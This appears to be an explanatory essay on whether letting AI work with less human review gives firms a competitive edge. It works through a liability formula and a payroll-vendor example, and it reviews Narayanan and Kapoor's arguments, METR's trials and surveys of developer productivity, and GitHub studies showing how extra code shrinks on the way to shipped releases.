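# Does giving AI more autonomy make a firm more competitive?

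## What a race to the bottom in AI autonomy requires

In a race to the bottom, rivals lower their safeguards in turn because each falls behind if it doesn't. With AI, the worry is that firms will let AI systems do more with fewer human checks, and that a firm that would rather keep its checks will have to drop them or lose its market. This worry rests on the factual claim that firms that check less do better than firms that check more.

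Suppose two firms sell payroll software. Both use an AI system to write updates, and at both an engineer reads every change before it goes out to customers. The first firm then drops this review, so it ships updates sooner and no longer pays engineers to read them. The second firm would be forced to follow only if four conditions held. The first firm's savings would have to exceed the cost of the mistakes its reviewers used to catch. It would have to turn the difference into something that wins customers, such as a lower price or a better product. The gain would have to last long enough to affect the second firm. Finally, the second firm would need to have no other way of matching the gain while keeping most of its review. If any of these conditions fails, the second firm can keep its review, though its managers may still panic and drop it for a gain that does not exist.

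Autonomy is how much an AI system does before a person checks, approves or corrects it. In programming, an interactive agent works alongside the developer in real time and has little autonomy. An autonomous agent completes a task alone and then submits a pull request, a proposed change to a program that someone reviews before merging it. A firm delegates when it lets an AI system carry out a task or make a decision. Oversight is people's review, approval and monitoring of the AI's work, and their power to stop it. The bold firm is the rival that delegates more with fewer checks, and the cautious firm is the one that delegates less or more slowly.

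A competitive edge is a lasting gain over rivals in profit, market share or survival. Faster work on a task does not by itself give a firm an edge. If a programmer finishes a change two hours early but it still waits until Monday for a tester, her employer has gained no edge. An externalized cost is harm from a firm's choice that falls on others. If a vendor's payroll program leaks the bank details of a client's employees, who never chose the software, and the vendor pays nothing towards their losses, the vendor has externalized that cost.

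### Three comparisons

Someone who claims that AI makes firms more competitive may be comparing firms that use AI to firms that do not, firms that give their AI more autonomy to firms that give it less, or firms that replace staff with AI to firms that give AI to their existing staff.

Using AI, replacing staff with it and giving it more autonomy are separate changes, as the payroll vendor's help desk shows. If the vendor gives its twenty agents an AI system that drafts replies, and a person reads and sends each one, it is using AI with little autonomy and no job losses. If it then dismisses ten agents and has the other ten approve every draft, it has replaced staff, but a person still checks each reply. If it instead keeps all twenty and lets the AI answer customers alone overnight, when nobody was on duty before, it has given the AI much more autonomy without cutting any jobs. The vendor's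 rivals would learn something different from a profitable year after each of these changes.

Only a comparison of more AI autonomy with less bears directly on whether competition pushes firms to reduce oversight. A firm may gain a lot from using AI but nothing further from dropping review. The other comparisons are still somewhat informative. If AI gave a firm no benefit, unsupervised AI would be unlikely to give it much, and a firm that cuts staff may also cut the people who checked the AI's work.

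Replacing staff can also start a race that does not depend on reduced oversight. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose workers are also customers. When a firm automates a job, it saves the wage, but most of the worker's lost spending would have gone to other firms. Each firm in the model knows exactly how automation lowers total spending, yet still automates more than is best for the firms as a group. Competition drives this externalized cost, and firms would not reduce it by inspecting every piece of work their machines produce.

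### The edge as a sum

For a firm deciding whether to drop a check, the gain or loss over a year comes to

$$E = Q + C - R - (b \times p \times L)$$

where *E* is the edge, *Q* the extra output that customers pay for, *C* the oversight cost saved, and *R* the rework, meaning the cost of repairing faults that a reviewer would have caught early. In the bracket, *b* is the share of the harm that the firm itself bears, *p* the added chance of a serious failure in the year, and *L* the size of the loss when one happens. Multiplying *p* by *L* gives the average yearly loss, and multiplying by *b* leaves the part that reaches the firm's own accounts.

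In an invented example, the payroll vendor drops review, which lets it sell $50,000 more output a year and saves $100,000 of engineers' time. It spends $40,000 more on rework, so it gains $110,000 a year before counting any disaster. Dropping review also adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak that does $10 million of damage, an average loss of $200,000 a year. If the vendor bears all of the damage, it ends up $90,000 a year worse off. If it bears 30%, its share of the average loss is $60,000 and it ends up $50,000 ahead. It breaks even if it bears 55%, or $110,000 a year.

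The decision and the danger are the same in all three cases. When the vendor bears 30% of the average yearly loss, it gains 50,000, while clients and their employees bear the remaining 140,000. Everyone taken together is still 90,000 worse off. So a race to the bottom can happen even if unsupervised AI does more harm than good, provided that others bear enough of the harm.

The share of the damage that a firm bears depends on outside pressure and on the firm's wealth. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name three sources of pressure towards safety: customers who leave or pay less, courts that award damages, and regulators. They doubt that any of the three works well for AI, since buyers can seldom tell how safe a complex system is and much of the harm falls on people who bought nothing. They also note that a company's ability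 to pay limits what a catastrophe can cost it. In the payroll example, a vendor with 3 million dollars and no insurance can bear at most 30% of a 10 million dollar leak, however strict the law. A rival with 50 million could bear the full cost. The poorer firm therefore gains 50,000 dollars from a choice that would cost the richer one 90,000, which is a reason to expect firms with little to lose to delegate most boldly.

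Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, set up a similar calculation in general form. Their firm picks a number of AI agents to deploy and a budget for verification. From its revenue it subtracts the cost of verification, the cost of computing and a charge for unverified risk, $\ell \times X_A$, with

$$X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$$

$L_a$ is the amount of agent labour, $s_v$ is the share of it that people can verify, and $\tau$ is how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people intend. The factor $\ell$, the "priced liability wedge", is the degree to which unverified risk costs the firm money, and it plays the same role as the share *b* above. The firm spends more on verification when $\ell$ is higher. It also spends more when it uses more agent labour, because more can go wrong, and less when the agents are better behaved. As $\ell$ approaches zero, the verification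 budget falls to the lowest feasible level.

That result at zero liability depends on a simplification. Catalini and colleagues solve for the verification budget by weighing only the cost of checking against the liability, leaving out revenue. In the full profit function, revenue also depends on the verified share, so a firm that nobody could sue would still have a reason to check its output wherever customers pay more for work they can rely on. This effect on revenue is the reason one might expect a market to preserve some oversight without help from courts or regulators.

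### Narayanan and Kapoor on markets, control and races

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to arrive over decades, as organisations learn to use it, with people staying in control. A growing part of human work, they predict, will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and keeping them in check. They expect market forces to be the main cause of this shift, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They grant that firms will be constantly tempted to let AI do ever larger tasks from end to end, but they think the resulting risks will hold them back.

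In terms of the formula, this assumes that rework and the firm's own share of the harm will usually cost it at least as much as it saves on oversight. That seems right for frequent, visible errors. A firm whose payroll program miscalculates tax every month will soon lose its customers. The assumption is weaker for rare failures, which a firm may go years without seeing, and for failures that hurt people who are not its customers.

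Narayanan and Kapoor call races to the bottom on safety extremely common in history, and they list American examples including fire safety in garment factories, food and worker safety in meatpacking, steamboats, mining, and early aviation. They attribute these races to companies' ability to externalize the cost of poor safety. Buyers could not judge how safe a product was, and workers could not judge how safe a factory was, so neither could reward careful firms. They argue that the race ends once regulation makes companies bear these costs. Regulators can do this through standards and inspections, liability for the outcome, or labels and certificates that let buyers see what they are getting. The essay does not trace how long each race lasted or how completely it stopped, so its examples are better evidence that such races happen than that regulation reliably ends them.

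They expect AI to vary by sector in the same way. They cite driverless cars as a case where safer companies do better, and social media as a case of the opposite, with TikTok pushing its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds. They attribute much of the difference to how easily harm can be traced to its source. When a driverless car hits someone, it is clear which company is involved, and its reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute what recommendation feeds do to people, so the companies that run them bear little of whatever harm there is. The payroll leak falls somewhere between, since stolen bank details don't show where they were taken from.

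Askell and colleagues had reached a similar explanation when they asked why pharmaceutical companies, which also profit from being quick to market, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They argue that regulation, liability and customers have together moved most of the cost of failure onto the company. They add that companies have less reason to race if the first to market gains little, or if latecomers do better by learning from its mistakes. They were writing about companies that develop AI, but the same reasoning applies to companies that adopt it. A payroll vendor whose clients sign three-year contracts, for example, gains little by shipping an update one week early.

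Like the people who fear a race, Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to erode the strict form of oversight they call human-in-the-loop control. Under it, a person must review and approve every action the AI takes. In most settings, they write, this destroys so much of the benefit of automation that either the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or the arrangement is "outcompeted by a less safe solution".

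Dropping human review is dangerous when the review was catching problems. If the reviewer approved everything, dropping the review saves a salary without making a leak more likely, so the firm gains no matter how much of the harm from a leak it would bear. The two cases can look the same from outside, because both firms can truthfully report that a human used to approve every change.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the slide stops short of the bottom because approval of every action is only one extreme kind of oversight. They list many cheaper kinds, including audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt the system past a set limit, access limited to what the task needs, and reversible actions. Suppose the payroll vendor in the invented example replaces full review with spot checks on the riskiest changes. It gets the same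 50,000 of extra output and saves 80,000 instead of 100,000. Extra rework costs 30,000, and the added chance of a leak is half a percentage point instead of two.

| Share of the harm the vendor bears | Yearly edge if it drops all review | Yearly edge if it keeps spot checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −90,000 | +50,000 |
| 55% | 0 | +72,500 |
| 30% | +50,000 | +85,000 |
| 0% | +110,000 | +100,000 |

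On these numbers, the vendor makes the most money by dropping all review only if it bears less than about 7% of the harm. Above that share, it makes more money with spot checks, so a rival that has dropped every check cannot force it to do the same. Competition would still have pushed both firms away from full review, but it would not push the vendor past spot checks.

This all depends on whether cheap checks catch the expensive failures, and one of the essay's own examples is discouraging. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis, which isn't known when a prediction would be useful.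 Epic had tested its product and still had a poor idea of how often it would fail. A firm that replaces full review with spot checks has to guess at *p* in much the same way.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were more confident, writing in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that keeping AI under control does not seem especially hard. They gave the example of medicine, where malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. All three make whoever delegates bear more of the harm, so the example supports the argument about externalized costs more than confidence in markets alone. In the same piece, they acknowledged that competition in legal services and scientific research is so strong that gains from AI feed arms races and yield little of value to society. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice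 as many motions, each needs it to keep up with the other, and the court is no closer to a just decision.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues instead that the most aggressive adopters will set the speed of adoption, whatever the cautious ones do. The Project accepts that the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor describe is useful in the early stages, but doubts it will hold once AI systems become far more capable.

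### What good evidence would look like

The best test would compare firms with similar sizes, products, customers and AI that differ in how much the AI does before a person checks it, and would track their profits, market shares and survival for years. Ideally, researchers would assign each firm's level of autonomy at random to rule out other explanations for the result. Few companies would agree to that, so the usual substitute is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among firms that adopted a practice with the change over the same period among similar firms that did not.

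Comparing firms that gave AI more autonomy with rivals that saw no need to change can be misleading, because the firms may have differed beforehand. One vendor drops human review because its software is already excellent, and another because it is running out of money. Measures of autonomy can also mislead. A policy requiring human approval is little evidence of how much autonomy the AI has unless someone has counted how often the reviewers reject anything.

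Years of data are needed because the failures are rare. In the payroll example, a bold firm has a 98% chance of avoiding the extra leak in any one year, and about a 90% chance of avoiding it for five years. After five years, about nine in ten bold firms would therefore look like winners, each 110,000 dollars a year ahead, even if they bear all the harm and boldness loses them 90,000 dollars a year on average. A study that followed 20 such firms for two years would have about a 45% chance of recording none of the extra leaks. A correctly calculated confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level (usually 95%), would be wide. If the study counted only firms still in business at the end, it would also leave out any that a leak had bankrupted.

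Short studies can also understate the gains for firms that give AI more autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David on electrification, whose productivity gains took nearly 40 years to show in the statistics after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. A firm that hands work to AI today may also pay for the reorganisation long before it profits from it. A trial that times programmers over a few weeks can measure extra output and some of the rework, but it is too short to capture a reorganisation that takes years or a one-in-fifty leak.

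## Randomized trials of AI help for software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed programmers on their everyday work, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that they were slower with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, counts this as the first independent randomized trial in the literature it covers. The AI models used are long out of date, so the result is a poor guide to what AI would do for a firm's programmers now. The trial still matters because METR also asked the programmers how much time AI had saved them, and their answers were badly wrong.

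### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

The sixteen developers worked on established open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. They had spent an average of five years on these projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. They reported how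 long each one took, including any corrections after a colleague's review.

Because the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, AI could not alter what counted as a task. Trials that count output don't have this protection. A developer who splits one change into three pull requests has tripled her count without doing any more work. Becker and colleagues instead estimated the change in time per task,

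$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

so that a value of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and a plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted an equation which in outline is

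$$\log T = a + bA + c\log F + \text{noise}$$

Here *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the forecast of how long it would take without AI, and *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The term in *F* adjusts for differences in difficulty, so *b* measures the effect of AI, and *S* is roughly $e^b - 1$. On this estimate, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the data are compatible with anything from a trivial slowdown to a severe one.

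Hardly anyone had expected a slowdown. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively. Despite this error, the developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

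### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, noting about every ten seconds what the developer was doing. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reading its output. They were also idle somewhat more often.

The paper examines 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and finds evidence for five. The developers overestimated AI, which would lead them to use it on tasks they could have done faster alone. They also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse on such projects. The AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Finally, the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written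 down. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line of code has to stay because other programs depend on it, but an AI system that sees only the code may remove it.

The evidence was mixed or missing for nine other explanations of the slowdown. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so some of them may have been building more than the task required. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier. The evidence on lack of practice was mixed. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody showed a clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. The paper has evidence against the remaining six explanations, which include cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. With only 16 developers, METR could not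 test any of these explanations firmly, and it describes the whole analysis as speculative.

One participant, who works on the code behind the web forum LessWrong, described the clean-up in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. He lost some of the time AI saved him to repeatedly fixing the same small faults, often breaches of his project's coding conventions. He wrote that he could have avoided much of this by storing standing instructions for the AI, but had been too lazy to do so. He was also struck by how much more capable the models had become in the few months since February.

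His account and the acceptance rate both suggest that the developers' checks made a difference. The developers rejected more than half of the AI system's suggestions, so a firm that had merged them all unread would have taken in a lot of code that experts on the project did not want.

Skipping the checks would not have saved much time either. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, the checks took about 11 minutes, so a developer who skipped them would still have needed roughly 108, assuming nothing else about the work changed. Handing over the whole task would also have saved the time spent on prompting and coding, but the agents of early 2025 were not ready for that. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own could often get the core of such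 a task right. It typically left out documentation and important tests, which someone would have had to add before the project accepted the change.

### The follow-up with late-2025 tools

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. During 2025, open-source developers increasingly adopted coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

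| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers the measured time savings unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were dropping out of the trial.

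Participants had to give up AI on about half of their tasks, and a growing share of developers were unwilling to do that. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers lost less money by refusing. Those who thought AI sped them up the most had the most to lose by joining, so the trial tended to miss the most enthusiastic users.

Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

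An invented example shows the effect on the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. With AI, six would take 1.8 hours each and the other four 0.8 hours each. If she submits only the first six to the trial, the measured saving is 10%. Across all ten, AI would cut her time from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%.

The same thing can happen after tasks are randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on tasks that turn out to be slow without AI, the average time for work without AI comes out too low, and AI looks less useful than it is.

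Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran. If an agent runs for forty minutes and its user spends ten of them giving instructions and reading the result, she could report ten minutes or forty, so reported times could be too short or too long. METR considered this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

METR judges that, on balance, these errors probably make the measured saving smaller than the true one. It notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. It also reports that some developers had shifted towards tasks that AI does well, and that some said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI. Both points bear on the value of the work, so even if the second trial understates how much time AI saved, it may not understate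 how much AI was worth to anyone who wanted the software.

### What developers believe about their speed

If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, researchers can instead ask them how much they gain. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students, and published the answers in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

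METR expected the claims about speed to be higher, because when AI makes a task quick, people do it even if they would otherwise have skipped it. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart of her data in an hour, when doing it by hand would have taken a 40-hour week. She was 40 times as fast on that task, but she would never have spent a week on the chart, so it is worth much less to her project than a week of her time. A firm earns money from the value of the work, so even an accurate claim about speed can exaggerate the firm's gain.

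There is good reason to doubt the claims. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it, a gap of about 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has compared beliefs with measurements for the same people and the same quantity. Survey respondents estimated that AI made their work in March 2025 1.3 times as valuable, although METR was then running a trial that found a slowdown. The respondents were mostly different people from the developers in that trial and did different work, so the slowdown does not prove their estimate wrong.

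METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made them more realistic or just more cautious.

The threefold speedup in the survey would mean spending two thirds less time on a task. In the second trial, the returning developers' estimate of −18% corresponds to working 1.2 times as fast, and even the most favourable end of their interval, −38%, to only 1.6 times. Part of the difference may come from who took part. People who are enthusiastic about AI stayed away from the trial, but they may have been more willing to answer the survey, which drew replies from only about 2% of the people METR emailed.

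METR (2026) has also tried a method that does not depend on people's impressions. It had a language model review 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had actually spent, depending on the person. The researcher who did the analysis believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower and treats these figures as a soft upper limit. The method assumes that staff would have done the same tasks without AI, so jobs like the researcher's chart count in full toward the savings.

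Later in 2026, METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic, where employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount.

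A manager who relies only on such reports can easily make a bad decision. In early 2025, developers like the sixteen in METR's trial would have told their firm that AI was saving them a fifth of their time. The firm might then have cut its prices, promised earlier delivery or given the AI more to do, even though tasks were taking almost a fifth longer with AI.

### Trials that found gains

Other randomized trials have found that AI makes developers faster. The largest is a set of three field experiments by Cui and co-authors, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. They tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes the main finding as a 26% increase in completed tasks, with larger gains for less experienced developers. It also reports that Copilot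 increased weekly pull requests by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and about 8% at Accenture.

Becker and colleagues cite two earlier trials that gave every developer the same task. In one at Google, by Paradis and co-authors, AI made developers 21% faster. In the other, by Peng and co-authors, developers with Copilot were 56% faster at building a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues consider the web server task unlike most software work and favorable to AI, since the AI's training data probably contained many similar programs.

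Their objection to Cui and co-authors is that developers can raise such counts by splitting up their work, which may account for part of the 26%. Microsoft may also have a conflict of interest, since it owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. But Cui and co-authors studied about 300 times as many developers as METR's first trial, and studied them at companies. METR's 16 developers were an unusual group, experts who had each spent years on one project. The company experiments are a better guide to what a typical employer gains by giving its programmers AI, at least for the tools they tested.

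Experience explains part of the disagreement. A newcomer can get answers from AI that she would otherwise have to look up or ask a colleague for, while an expert already knows them and mainly gets a draft to correct. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that in the experiments by Cui and co-authors, developers who were new to their company gained more. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) says that senior developers who knew their code showed little or no gain. The other two summaries do not go that far, but this stronger claim would fit METR's first trial well.

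The effect of AI help also depends on the code. A change to a million lines of ten-year-old code has to fit with all the earlier decisions, whereas a small web server written from scratch has none to fit. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in code the developer does not know. If those gains are real, a young company writing its first product should expect more from AI than an established one maintaining an old product, even if both buy the same tool.

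Newer tools did not always come with better results in these trials. Developers showed gains with Copilot, the older kind of tool, in the company experiments, but a slowdown with the more advanced Cursor in METR's first trial. Something other than the tool must explain the difference, most likely the people, the code or the way of measuring. METR's ten returning developers give a clearer view of the tools' effect, because they went from a slowdown in the first trial to an apparent time saving less than a year later. But the six who did not return may have been different, and the pay and the mix of tasks had changed.

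A pilot from November 2026 avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a program that further trains an existing AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

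This result comes from one task in a small pilot, which METR published as a preliminary note. It suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal, and that a trial's result may go out of date within months. It is weaker evidence of a competitive edge, because a firm that switches to the better model first may pull ahead for a while, but its rivals can usually buy the same model.

### Access is not autonomy

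The trials that compare working with AI to working without it randomized who could use AI, or on which tasks, but not how much the AI did before a person checked it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the developers in METR's first trial used their agent interactively. Another developer usually reviewed the finished change, whether or not AI had helped to write it. Some participants in the second trial ran several agents at once and presumably watched each less closely, but they had chosen to work that way.

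The same is true of a study that *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes, in which researchers watched 19 developers work with Cursor. Those who gave the agent a whole task at once succeeded less often than those who split it into parts and gave it one part at a time. Handing over less at a time may have helped them, or developers who understood the problem better may have found it easier to split up and would have done better either way.

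An experiment on oversight would give every developer the same AI and randomly assign whether someone reads the AI's code before it goes into the product. Like METR's trials, it would measure work on tasks, not a firm's position in its market. If the developers at two competing firms all finish their tasks 18% sooner with the same tool, neither firm gains an advantage over the other.

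## From more code to more shipped software

A payroll vendor's customers pay for a program that works. Before they get it, someone has to review each code change, combine it with everyone else's, test the result and release it. The randomized trials timed developers on tasks or counted the tasks they finished, so they provide little evidence about these later steps. Researchers can follow the work further using the records developers leave as they write, review and publish code.

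*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies the use of AI tools by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. It covers three kinds of tool, in order of increasing autonomy: autocomplete (GitHub Copilot's code suggestions), interactive agents and autonomous agents.

### Matching adopters with developers from a year earlier

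People often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the tool. To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues ran a matched event study, a form of difference-in-differences that aligns developers' records on the week of adoption. They paired each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted any of the tools, who was active on GitHub at the same point one year earlier, and who had written about as much code over the preceding eleven weeks. They took the matches from the previous year because by 2025 many developers were using AI without leaving a public trace, so their output would have been a poor measure of work without AI.

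Suppose a developer averages four commits (saved bundles of related changes) a week. Six months after adopting an agent, she averages nine, a rise of 125%. Over the same months a year earlier, a similar developer matched to her went from four to five, a rise of 25%. The agent's estimated effect on her is the difference, 100 percentage points. The main results average these differences over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting with the tool has died down.

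Several checks support the method. Adopters and their matches followed parallel paths before adoption. The estimate for autocomplete, 36% more commits, is fairly close to the 26% more completed tasks in the randomized experiments by Cui and co-authors, though Demirer and Musolff worked on both studies. Among the earliest users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the effect jumped when a better model came out in late 2025, but it did not jump among early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same.

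Demirer and colleagues also applied the method to two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Both produced a spike in activity that soon faded, leaving no clear long-run effect for GitHub Pro and 23% more commits for Docker. Even if Docker's whole 23% were an error in the method, subtracting it from the 109% for interactive agents would leave 86%.

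The estimate for autonomous agents is weaker because it has no comparison group. Nobody has agent-written commits before adopting an agent, so Demirer and colleagues counted those commits and divided by the developer's earlier output. Because people who adopt autonomous agents usually use interactive ones too, the researchers credited autonomous agents with the commits in pull requests those agents wrote, and interactive agents with any increase in developers' other commits.

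### What the extra code turned into

The gains shrink on the way from code to finished software.

| Change per developer, weeks 21 to 30 | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate |

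Some accounts of the study credit autonomous agents with the 741% rise in lines of code, but that figure belongs to interactive agents.

Demirer and colleagues add up the columns and estimate that, after rounding, commits rise 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% with all three tools. With all three, projects rise only 50% and releases 30%. No single group of developers recorded the 180% rise, because the autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed in 2022 and the other two come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

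The drop from 180% to 30% also slightly overstates how much the effect shrinks, because the first figure includes autonomous agents and the second does not. Autonomous agents cannot publish a release themselves, so the researchers did not estimate an effect for them. Without these agents, commits rise by about 145% and releases by 30%. If an autonomous agent's code helped its user release more often, those releases would count towards the 20% for interactive agents. So the study cannot show whether the tools with the most autonomy lead to more shipped software.

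The 30% figure is uncertain. It covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, about a quarter of those in the autocomplete sample. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users, but only about 1% among users of GitHub's interactive agent and hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex. Neither of the last two increases is distinguishable from zero. Developers who adopted Docker, which is not an AI tool, also made 12% more releases. If the method overstates the effect of AI by that much, the increase would be about 8% for interactive agents and zero for autocomplete.

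The percentages are also averages across developers, so they can mislead a firm that cares about total output. If AI takes one developer from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the firm's total rises only 11%, from 101 to 112. Demirer and colleagues found smaller percentage gains for more active developers. In the most active quarter, who had been making about 20 commits a week, interactive agents raised commits by 62% and autonomous agents by 7%. In the least active quarter, the gains were 217% and 105%. A firm full of productive programmers should expect much less than the average gains, especially from autonomous agents.

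### The weak link

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with the economic idea of a weak link. When a product needs several steps and none can easily replace another, the scarcest one limits total output. Suppose AI lets the payroll vendor's engineers write ten times as many changes, but the only reviewer can still read just twenty a week. The vendor still gains, because the reviewer can pick the twenty most useful changes, but its output does not rise tenfold.

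How much of a gain survives depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, and people do the same amount of work as before at the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

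$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $\theta$ is the weight on what arrives from the earlier stage, as opposed to the people's own work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3.

As a simplified illustration, take equal weights, so that $\theta$ is one half. If AI doubles the output of the first stage, the formula averages $2^{-3}$, or 0.125, with 1 to get 0.5625. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so the final product rises by 21%. A tenfold rise in AI output raises it by 26%. No larger rise can take it past 26%, because the AI's term in the formula is by then close to zero and only the people's half is left.

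The actual estimate of the weight on the earlier stage is about 0.75, which raises the ceiling for a single stage to 59%. But five steps separate lines of code from releases, and the gain shrinks at each one. If AI helped only with writing code, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. This is close to the 10% that the researchers measured for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code.

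Agents do better because they also help with later steps. An interactive agent can summarize a change for its reviewer, and an autonomous agent can open a pull request by itself. In the model, the same boost has a larger effect on the final product when it comes later in the process, because fewer human steps remain to limit it.

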